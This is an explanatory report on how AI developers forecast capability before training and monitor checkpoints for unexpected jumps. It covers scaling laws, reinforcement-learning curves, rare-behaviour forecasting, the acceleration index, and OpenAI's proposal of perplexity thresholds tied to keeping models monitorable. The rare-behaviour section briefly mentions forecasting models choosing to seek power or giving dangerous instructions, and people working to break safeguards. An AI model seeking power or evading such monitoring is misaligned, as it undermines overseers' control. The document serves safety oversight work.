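# Monitoring AI Training Runs Against Predicted Capability

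## How frontier models are trained and tested

Monitoring a training run against predicted capability is a safety practice for developers of large AI models. Before training begins, the developer forecasts how well the model will do on chosen tests. During training, the developer tests saved copies of the model and compares their scores with the forecast. If a copy scores far above the forecast, the developer has reason to pause and investigate before training the model further or deploying it. The practice matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence, because nobody has experience with systems that capable.

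### From plan to release

The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they make them, so an open project is a better guide. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents how the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence made six language models, including the training logs. The largest has about 375 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and uses about 23 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The team compares it mainly with other open models. A leading company's training run is probably much larger, but the steps come in much the same order.

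Pre-training takes most of the computing, so the K2 team settled the main choices beforehand on small trial models. One was the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates to its parameters. The team had planned to use about 67 million tokens, close to the figure for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier open model. It then trained small models of three widths, once with a scaled-down version of that batch and once with roughly half of it. Halving the batch lowered the models' final error on their training text by 3 to 5 per cent, and the team cut the batch for the big run to 34 million tokens. But even this early, modest kind of forecasting is noisy. On text kept out of training, the smaller batch lowered the error by about 1 per cent at best, and at one width the error was slightly higher.

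In pre-training, the large model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material over 450,000 steps. At each step, the model predicts the next token at every point in a batch of text, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. At leading companies, this stage lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

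The K2 software saved a copy of the model, called a *checkpoint*, about every 250 steps. Checkpoints exist mainly so that a run can resume after a hardware fault. The team deleted older ones to save space but usually kept one every 5,000 steps, or every 168 billion tokens of text, for evaluation. Testing a model partway through training therefore adds the work of running the tests but doesn't require saving extra copies.

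The model then went through mid-training, a stage that used another 1.9 trillion tokens. This data was more carefully selected and included longer documents and records of AI agents at work. Frontier models now generally have such a stage, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026).

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks instead of predicting existing text. The K2 team trained five specialist versions, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. A verifier scored the outcome of each attempt, and the training algorithm made high-scoring behavior more likely. The team then merged the specialists into one model and finished with fine-tuning, in this case further training on worked demonstrations. RL and fine-tuning together are called post-training, which took 13.3 days for the largest K2 model. The term *training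 run* covers the whole process from the first pre-training step to the final model.

Although post-training is relatively short, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from this stage and from extra computing at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Earlier gains came largely from bigger pre-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* found that scores from *base models*, the product of pre-training, did not reliably track results after post-training. Its method therefore gives candidate models the same short round of fine-tuning before measuring them. The paper dealt mostly with software engineering, so the finding may not hold for every ability. Still, a developer who tests only during pre-training could be falsely reassured about a model that will perform quite differently a month later.

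A developer can then use the finished model internally, release it to the public, or do one and later the other. Outsiders know especially little about models in internal use. The K2 team published everything, including checkpoints. It describes the safety check as the last step in the development cycle, after the team has tuned the model to run efficiently.

### Loss, compute and capability tests

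During pre-training, engineers watch the *loss*, the average error of the model's predictions. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, then over $N$ tokens

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}.$$

Lower is better. *Perplexity* carries the same information in a more readable form: roughly, the number of equally likely options among which the model is choosing. The K2 team changed its data mixture partway through pre-training, and over the first hundred steps on the new mixture the loss averaged 1.10, a perplexity of 3.0. Over the last thousand steps it averaged 0.98, a perplexity of about 2.7. (These are losses on the training text. A stricter measurement uses held-out text, which the model has never trained on, but the two run close together as long as little text repeats.)

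The loss was 0.88 just before the training data changed. It was higher afterward because the model was predicting different text, not because it had suddenly forgotten much of what it knew. *K2-Horizon* warns that the two levels are not directly comparable. Loss precisely measures how well a model predicts a particular body of text, but it does not measure whether the model can find a flaw in software.

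*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for K2's pre-training. Because methods improve, the same amount of compute achieves more each year, so some developers use *effective compute*, which adjusts for better algorithms and data. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the operations, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP using it counts as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute.

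A *capability test*, or evaluation, gives the model tasks, such as answering exam questions, repairing bugs or breaking into a simulated network, and scores the results. The score depends on both the model and *elicitation*, the testers' effort to bring out all the model can do through prompts, tools and fine-tuning. A model with safety training may fail a test on weapons because it refuses to answer, and a raw checkpoint may fail because it has not yet learned to follow instructions. In both cases, the low score is weak evidence of what the model could do for a determined user. The K2 team tested its models on a suite of ten measures after each stage of mid-training, and cautioned that these scores are not directly comparable with those of other companies' models. Its checkpoints had already seen instructions and agent records, an advantage over ordinary base models, but had not been through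 post-training.

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. A *frontier safety framework* is the document that sets out the thresholds, the tests and the safeguards. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, nine cover when or how often to test, and eight give conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the twelve, finds many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has kept them, and reports a median score of about 18 per cent.

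### Predict, measure, compare, act

In a simple case of monitoring a training run against predicted capability, suppose a developer forecasts that its model will solve 40 to 50 per cent of the tasks in a cybersecurity test halfway through training, but the halfway checkpoint solves 65 per cent. The developer repeats the test to rule out a fluke, pauses the run, and finds out why the score was higher than forecast before resuming.

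A commitment to monitor training runs against predicted capability contains four promises: to test at intervals, to forecast, to compare the results with the forecast, and to act on a deviation. People often treat them as one, but a developer can keep some without the others. A company that tests every checkpoint but never wrote down what it expected has no basis for calling a result surprising. Another may forecast carefully but ignore the forecast once training starts. A third may compare its results with the forecast without having committed to act if they differ.

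The K2 run contains a small working version of the full loop, built for another purpose. Every 30 minutes, a program checks the last 35 minutes of training loss. If the loss is above 0.97 for ten steps in a row, and above 1.2 for at least one of them, the program restarts the run from an earlier checkpoint. It therefore compares a measurement with an expectation (the two limits) and responds automatically. But it reacts only when the loss is too high, that is, when training is going wrong. It would not flag a model that was learning much faster than expected, and it does not check capability scores.

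The same run offers some evidence that interrupting training is practical. The team rolled the largest model back past its latest checkpoint 40 times during pre-training, and the longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, under 1 per cent of the total. The comparison is limited, because a safety investigation would presumably take longer than a restart and would keep expensive chips from their planned work in the meantime.

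### Where the idea came from

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, was an early paper on testing AI models for such risks. It was published in May 2023 by a group that included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. They argued that developers need to test both whether a model is capable of extreme harm and whether it is inclined to cause it. Monitoring a training run against a capability forecast bears on the first question.

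They advise developers to evaluate weaker models before a training run, either from previous runs or from experiments leading up to the new one, and to try to forecast the planned run's results. During the run, researchers could test for extreme risks at regular intervals. If results are concerning enough, the developer should delay the run, or pause it if it has started, and then study the problem, change the training method or train a smaller model. They also suggest that a well-run company would have other useful work ready for the idle chips and would avoid firm promises to customers about release dates.

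Forecasting, testing and acting are all included, but comparing test results with the forecast is not, at least not explicitly. The forecast informs a risk assessment made before training, and a concerning result justifies a pause whether or not anyone foresaw it. A model that turned out far stronger than forecast, but still not dangerous, would not obviously call for a response.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (October 2023) describes how developers could check a model's capabilities against predictions during training. Before training, they would test predecessor or similar models to learn how dangerous capabilities grow with size. During pre-training and fine-tuning, they would test the model itself, possibly at checkpoints fixed in advance, in part to "identify inaccuracies in pretraining predictions". They could use the results to decide whether to pause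 or adjust training. Developers would also tell the government before training which dangerous capabilities they predict, and during training which ones have emerged "and whether these were expected". With both reports, the government could compare the predictions with the results itself.

The document includes all four elements, but as options. The UK government described it as a menu of practices, some in use and some only under discussion, and said it was not policy that anyone had to enact.

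At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to voluntary safety commitments. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to assess the risks of their models across the life cycle, including "as appropriate, before and during training". They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, monitor how close a model was to crossing one, and publish a safety framework. In extreme cases, they would not develop a model at all. By METR's count, four more companies have since joined.

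These commitments are firmer than the British menu about thresholds but vaguer about prediction, with no explicit duty to forecast a model's capability or to check a forecast against results. A risk assessment made before training arguably has to rest on some expectation of capability, because there is no model yet to test. Belfield (2025) takes roughly this view in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, arguing that companies ought to have capability predictions already to fulfil their other commitments, so sharing them with governments would take little extra effort. He also argues that companies should watch for surprises during training, since nobody can predict perfectly what a given amount of compute and data will produce. That seems a fair reading of what the commitments need to work. But nobody can later check an expectation that a company never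 wrote down, and the words "as appropriate" let each company decide how much assessment to do before the run is over.

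## What can be predicted before a training run

How much a developer can predict before a training run depends on what it is trying to forecast. The final loss is the easiest to predict, scores on specific tests are harder, and the results of RL are harder still. The main published method for forecasting rare behaviours needs a finished model. Developers can also extrapolate from their existing models instead of forecasting an individual run, which is how Anthropic looks for signs that progress is speeding up.

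### Loss

To forecast loss, researchers train a series of small models with the method they plan to use for the big one, then fit a curve to the results:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is training compute and $L$ is the final loss. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large the model, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the rest of the loss, which shrinks by the same fraction each time compute grows tenfold. With $\alpha = 0.05$, that fraction is about 11 per cent. Researchers call this kind of formula a *scaling law*, but it describes a pattern in past results and could stop holding at some larger size.

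OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful prediction. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to models that had each used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results, and the final loss was very close to it. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its internal codebase, which GPT-4 had not seen in training.

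OpenAI could extrapolate that far because it trained the small models in the same way as the large one. A scaling law applies only to the training recipe it was fitted to. When the K2 team halved its batch size, its small models reached a lower training error, so a curve fitted at the old batch size would have been slightly wrong for the new one. A developer that changes its data, model design or optimiser after fitting the curve has to fit it again.

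The floor is also hard to estimate. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and estimated it at 1.69 for their training data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed some of those results from a published chart for *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024). They reported that the original fit matched the points poorly, and their own fit gave a floor of about 1.82. The estimates differ by 0.13, and a developer who wants to infer capability from loss needs a much smaller error than that.

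### Test scores

Researchers usually forecast a test score in two steps. They first predict the loss from compute, as above, and then predict the score from the loss, using an S-shaped curve fitted to existing models. On this curve, models with high loss fail nearly everything, the score climbs steeply as loss falls, and models with low loss pass nearly everything.

An invented example shows what this does to errors. Suppose a developer measures compute as a multiple $c$ of a small trial run and fits the law $L = 1.7 + c^{-0.05}$. The planned run will use 10,000 times the compute of the trial, so the forecast loss is 2.331. Now suppose the true exponent is 0.055. The loss will be 2.303, which is about 1 per cent lower, and few engineers would call the forecast a bad one. But let the score on some test follow

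$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{40(L-2.33)}}.$$

The first loss gives a score of 49 per cent and the second gives 75 per cent. Near the middle of this curve, a change of 0.01 in loss changes the score by about ten percentage points.

The developer could not easily have caught the mistake beforehand. At 100 times the trial compute, the two exponents imply losses of 2.494 and 2.476, and scores of 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, both of which look like a model that can't do the task. An honest forecast for the finished model would include the uncertainty about the exponent and give a range of 49 to 75 per cent, before counting any uncertainty about the second curve. A finished model that scored 70 per cent would fall within that range and so would not count as a surprise, though it is far above the developer's central guess.

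To fit the second curve, a developer needs models that fall on its steep part, but small trial models mostly fall at the bottom. Meta filled this gap with models from an older generation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used trial runs of up to 10²² FLOP to predict how much probability the new flagship would give to the correct answers on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Meta then converted that prediction into accuracy with a curve fitted to both the trial models and the finished Llama 2 models. The flagship used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the forecast was only slightly too low. A company training its first large model, or testing for an ability that none of its older models has, would have no older results to fill in the steep part of the curve.

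OpenAI's other prediction for GPT-4 got round the problem by choosing its questions. The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. OpenAI found that an average of the logarithm of the pass rate followed a power law in compute,

$$-\,\mathrm{E}\big[\ln(\text{pass rate})\big] = a\,C^{-k},$$

and extrapolated it from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the group it chose to display was very accurate and most of the others were nearly as good, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The formula needs a pass rate above zero. Where the small models never solve a problem, however often they try, there is nothing to extrapolate from. That is a serious restriction for safety purposes, since the tasks that worry people most tend to be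 ones that small models never complete.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, 2024) used the two-step method to predict the performance of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from trial models trained with about 1 per cent as much compute. The predictions were within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests. Errors were larger on four others, and scores on the hard-to-predict tests also varied more from checkpoint to checkpoint. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) predicted average error over 17 tasks using a twentieth of the target's compute. The team chose the tasks partly because models scored clearly above chance on them. Averaging helps because prediction errors on different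 tasks can cancel out, but a good forecast of the average is of little use to a developer worried about one dangerous skill.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues offered an explanation in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Across five model families and twelve multiple-choice tests, they found that each step in turning a model's raw probabilities into a score weakened the relationship with compute. The calculation starts with the probability the model gives the correct answer among all possible text. The next step compares this with the probabilities of the few wrong answers on offer, and the last records only whether the correct answer ranked highest.

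Much of the difficulty in predicting scores came from the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.30, but raises the probability of one tempting wrong answer from 0.10 to 0.35. Its score on that question falls from one to zero, because the wrong answer is now more likely than the right one. So a forecaster also needs to know what probability the model will give each wrong answer, and loss averaged over a huge body of text contains very little information about that. A partial remedy is to forecast the probability of the correct answer and leave the score until later. But that works only when the tester can write down the correct answer in advance, and a test in which the model breaks into a simulated network may have thousands of acceptable routes.

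In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined existing results on 46 tasks and found that performance improved as smoothly as the method requires in only 39 per cent of cases. In the others it was noisy, flat, falling, or flat until a sudden rise (the pattern behind the debate about emergent abilities). They also found that apparently harmless changes in the set-up, such as measuring loss on a different body of text, could change the pattern completely. The models were small by frontier standards, and a good forecaster would choose tasks on which performance improves smoothly, but a developer can't assume that this will be true of a new test.

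Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues are more hopeful. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (December 2025), they skipped the intermediate step and fitted the logarithm of accuracy directly to compute, for models of up to 17 billion parameters. When the ratio of training text to model size was fixed, a simple power law fitted well and extrapolated better than the two-step method, as one would expect when errors from two fits no longer compound. This approach doesn't address tasks that every small model fails.

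### Results of reinforcement learning

All of these forecasts concern pre-training. Much of the recent gain in capability comes from post-training, but researchers have had much less time to look for scaling laws in RL. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* also gave reason to doubt that scores before post-training predict scores after it well.

A large public study is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 hours of processor (GPU) time on it. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems with checkable answers. At intervals, they gave each model 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the share of attempts that succeeded. Then they fitted

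$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}},$$

where $R_0$ is the success rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling that training would approach if it went on forever. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply it climbs. To take made-up values, a model that starts at 20 per cent with a ceiling of 60 reaches 40 per cent at $C_{\text{mid}}$. If $B$ is 2, doubling the compute from there brings it to 52.

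In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and extended it to 100,000. The later results followed the curve closely. For a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and extended the curve to 45,000. They repeated the same recipe three times and judged that the estimated ceiling, 0.61 for the smaller model, was accurate to within about ±0.02. The hypothetical two-step forecast above, by comparison, was uncertain by 26 points.

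But these forecasts extrapolate over a much shorter range. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss spanned a factor of 10,000 in compute, while the factors here are 2 and about 2.8. The curve is also fitted to points from the early part of the same run whose end it predicts, so the forecast is made during training. A developer could use it to decide whether to continue an RL run, but not to register a prediction before the run starts, unless it has already done a long run with a similar model and recipe.

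The formula itself shows why a short trial is not enough. When $C$ is far below $C_{\text{mid}}$, it reduces to

$$R(C) - R_0 \approx \frac{A - R_0}{C_{\text{mid}}^{B}}\;C^{B}.$$

The ceiling and the midpoint now appear only as a single ratio. A model can therefore produce the same early results whether it is approaching a high ceiling slowly or a low one quickly, and measurements can't distinguish the two cases until the curve starts to bend. This matters because Khatri and colleagues found that recipes differ in their ceilings, and that a method that is ahead at small compute can fall behind at large compute. Other choices, such as how to average the loss or order the problems, mostly changed how fast a model approached the ceiling.

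The test problems also came from the same source as the training problems, whereas a frontier company trains on many kinds of task at once and cares about abilities it never trained for directly. The K2 team merged five separately trained specialists, and a curve fitted to any one of them probably would not have predicted how the merged model performed.

### Rare behaviours

Some behaviours are so rare that testers may never see them. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests has about a 99% chance of missing this, but it will happen about a thousand times in a service that handles a billion requests.

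Jones, Tong and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), start from the fact that some requests are far more likely than others to set off a given behaviour. For each request in a test they estimate this chance, $p$, either by calculating how probable a particular harmful answer is or by sampling many answers. The chance can be tiny and still measurable, so they get information even from a test in which nothing bad happens. They then convert it to a score,

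$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and look only at the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use for floods, suggests that the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above $\psi$ should fall roughly along a straight line. Fit the line to the worst few requests in the test, extend it, and it gives an estimate of the worst request among a thousand times as many.

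Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst of 1,000 test requests has about a two-in-a-billion chance of producing the behaviour, which is a score of −3. If the line falls by 2 for each unit of $\psi$, the worst of a million requests scores about 0.45, which is a 53 per cent chance. The answers from the small test alone would not have revealed this risk.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and choosing to seek power, extrapolating across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of requests. Their forecasts of the worst request's risk were accurate to within a factor of ten 86 per cent of the time. That would be too imprecise for forecasting a test score, but it is quite useful here because the alternative is often to report zero.

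Unlike the other three forecasts, this one extrapolates from a few requests to many for a single existing model, and it doesn't predict the next model's behavior. A developer could run it on a predecessor before training and on checkpoints during training, but nobody has shown that the fitted line changes predictably as compute grows. The extrapolation also assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, which may not be true of requests from people trying to break a model's safeguards, because they learn from each other.

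### The trend across releases

A developer that can't forecast a run from trial models can still estimate how capable the next model would be if recent progress continued. This requires a common scale, because no single test can measure both early and later models. Early models fail every question on a test hard enough for later models, which get every question right on easier tests.

The research organisation Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index to provide one. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe the method, which comes from the statistics of school examinations, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They model the score of model $m$ on test $b$ as

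$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability (not compute, in this formula), $D_b$ is the test's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A program then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. If a test had difficulty 140 and $\alpha_b = 0.1$, a model at 130 would score 27 per cent and a model at 150 would score 73. Two models that never sat the same test can still have comparable values, as long as a chain of shared tests connects them. Only differences between values mean anything, so Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

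Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which can include models it has not released. To detect acceleration, one plots the index against time, fits one line to the models before some date and another to those after it, and divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 1 means the pace of progress has not changed. In 2026, Anthropic has included such estimates in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimated speedup was 1.5 or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model.

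METR checked the trend with internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It estimated that the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That interval is wide for forecasting. If the old pace had been 12 points a year (an invented figure), the next six months would bring between 9 and 17 points. A developer comparing its next model with the trend would have to treat quite a strong result as normal.

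The answer also depends on which models are plotted. With unreleased models included, one can't argue that progress took a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the same pace, though thezvi allows that one could argue this from public models alone. METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A slope calculated from released models can therefore lag well behind a company's internal models. Even a company with all the data will recognise a change of pace only some time after it has begun, because it takes several models to establish a new slope.

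METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, The Indian Express reports, and it attributed most of the present speedup to AI help with research. A scaling law fitted to an old training recipe would therefore have predicted too little capability, even with the new compute figure. Effective compute is meant to correct for this, but calculating it requires an estimate of how much the methods have improved, and the methods' rate of improvement was itself changing. People who follow the field closely did not foresee the acceleration either. By thezvi's account, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

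Anthropic gave METR forecasts of a future model's metrics, among other material, according to a passage that thezvi quotes. Their accuracy remains private, as does most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

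### A limit set in perplexity

Perplexity is the quantity that developers forecast best, and OpenAI would base safety rules on it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post of 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, for example a successor to the present practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

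At the end of the month, OpenAI took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. It called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and said that, combined with other evaluations, it was the most promising basis for capability thresholds. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

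The first post included log-perplexities, another name for loss, measured on OpenAI's internal code. Companies normally keep such figures secret. The perplexities below are calculated on the assumption that the logarithms are natural, which is the usual convention.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
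| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| a later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | further transformative capabilities, of unknown kind |

Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the last row is an extrapolation, not the ceiling that Pachocki wants the industry to adopt.

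He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better pre-training, and that perplexity tracks pre-training and will continue to do so after today's tests are no longer useful. This makes perplexity attractive for monitoring, because engineers already measure loss throughout pre-training and can forecast it from small runs. A developer could therefore estimate beforehand the loss a planned run would reach and whether it would cross the limit.

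It could not be used to predict what the model would then be able to do. Pachocki acknowledges in the OpenAI post that nobody could have known in advance that these abilities would appear at these values, and that he doesn't know what will appear at 0.70. This uncertainty is a reasonable argument for caution, since a limit is arguably most useful when nobody knows what lies beyond it. But the argument depends on perplexity and capability staying closely connected, and OpenAI's own figures give some reason to doubt that they do.

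A limit defined by perplexity alone would have barely reflected OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, because nearly all of it came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the published chart as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Perplexity then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards as capabilities rose, but thezvi doubts how much one can infer from the match, since almost everything in this field improves with time.

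Pachocki lists four weaknesses of his own proposal in the OpenAI post. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but doesn't change its perplexity. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. The values are hard to compare between laboratories, which train on different data and test on different text. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), TechCrunch's report highlighted the difficulty of comparing laboratories and the failure to capture gains from reasoning, and added that outsiders cannot verify the values.

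The unknown floor, $E$ in the scaling law, determines how much of the avoidable error a given drop in loss removes. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 per cent of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same drop would remove 13 per cent. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models near the floor, so evenly spaced limits on loss would correspond to uneven steps in capability.

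Comparison between companies looks more tractable. Part of the difficulty is that developers split text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. A loss of 1.0 on tokens averaging five bytes is equivalent to a loss of 0.8 on tokens averaging four, since both come to 0.29 bits per byte. In a statement quoted by thezvi, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte for this reason. He also reported a figure of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's own test text, which OpenAI had let Microsoft use. Because Microsoft uses the same tokens, he could compare the number directly, and he placed the model near the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. But he called that access a special case. An industry standard would need test text that every developer can use and none has trained on, and internal code is a narrow sample of what models do.

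Most of the proposal is still unspecified. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as Reuters noted in a report cited by IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The "other evaluations" matter just as much because they would have to detect whatever post-training adds, and their results are the ones developers are worst at forecasting.

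What developers can predict now may become harder to predict. Pachocki thinks that as soon as 2027 AI systems could conceivably produce a rapid series of advances in pre-training, and he says in the OpenAI post that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the company's latest models. Each advance would change the training recipe, and with it the curve relating loss to compute. In the invented example above, raising the exponent from 0.05 to 0.055 had the same effect on loss as using two and a half times the compute, so a developer relying on last year's curve could reach an agreed limit with less than half the compute it had planned for.

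## What counts as an unexpected jump

An unexpected jump is a gain in capability that goes beyond the range the developer forecast, after allowing for measurement noise. If $s$ is the measured score, $\mathrm{SE}$ its standard error and $u$ the top of the forecast range, a simple rule is to call the result a jump when

$$s - 2\,\mathrm{SE} > u.$$

Take the earlier example of a developer who forecasts 40 to 50 per cent on a cybersecurity test and measures 65. If the test has 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.8 points and the left side comes to about 55, so this is a jump. If the test has only 25 tasks, the standard error is 9.5 points and the left side is about 46. The model might simply have been lucky, and the developer needs more tasks before drawing a conclusion. (If the forecast range already includes sampling noise, subtracting the noise again would hide real jumps.)

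On this definition, whether a result is a jump depends on the forecast, so the same score can be a jump for one developer and routine for another. A developer that forecasts a score of 10 to 90 per cent will almost never record a jump, so the width of the range matters as much as its centre. The only way to judge whether the width reflects the developer's actual uncertainty is to check how often its past ranges contained the result.

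### What people mistake for a jump

A steep rise isn't an unexpected jump if the forecast included it. A developer that had fitted the right curve would have expected the rise in the previous section's invented example, from almost nothing at 100 times the trial compute to 49 per cent at 10,000 times. A rise from 20 to 27 per cent looks small on a chart, but on a large test it is an unexpected jump if the forecast was 20 to 22 per cent.

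Scoring rules can also make steady progress look abrupt, especially when a test gives no partial credit. Averaging can have the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that combining easy and hard questions in one score can create an apparent threshold that doesn't appear when each group is scored separately. It recommends checking a claimed jump against other metrics, data subsets and prompts, and looking for a mechanism inside the model.

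Better elicitation can raise a score without any change in the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of interactive environments that humans can all solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7 per cent on the test with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working text. A developer that changed software between two checkpoints could mistake such a 37-point difference for a leap in capability. The developer can check this by running the older checkpoint again with the new software. If its score rises too, the model has not jumped, but the earlier measurements were too low.

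A large difference between two released models is weak evidence that either training run departed from its forecast. The developer may have changed the data, model size and training method, and may have expected the whole difference. Most public discussion of jumps is about differences between releases because outsiders rarely see anything else.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of cases where scores stayed near chance over a wide range of training compute, then rose well above chance. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models could barely add or subtract three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10²²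 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP.

This definition of emergence assumes a crude forecast that flat performance will stay flat. Wei and colleagues give an example where that forecast would have been wrong. On Word in Context, where a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design or the way they had trained it was the cause. Google later trained PaLM, a model of broadly the same design, with about eight times as much compute, and it scored well above chance.

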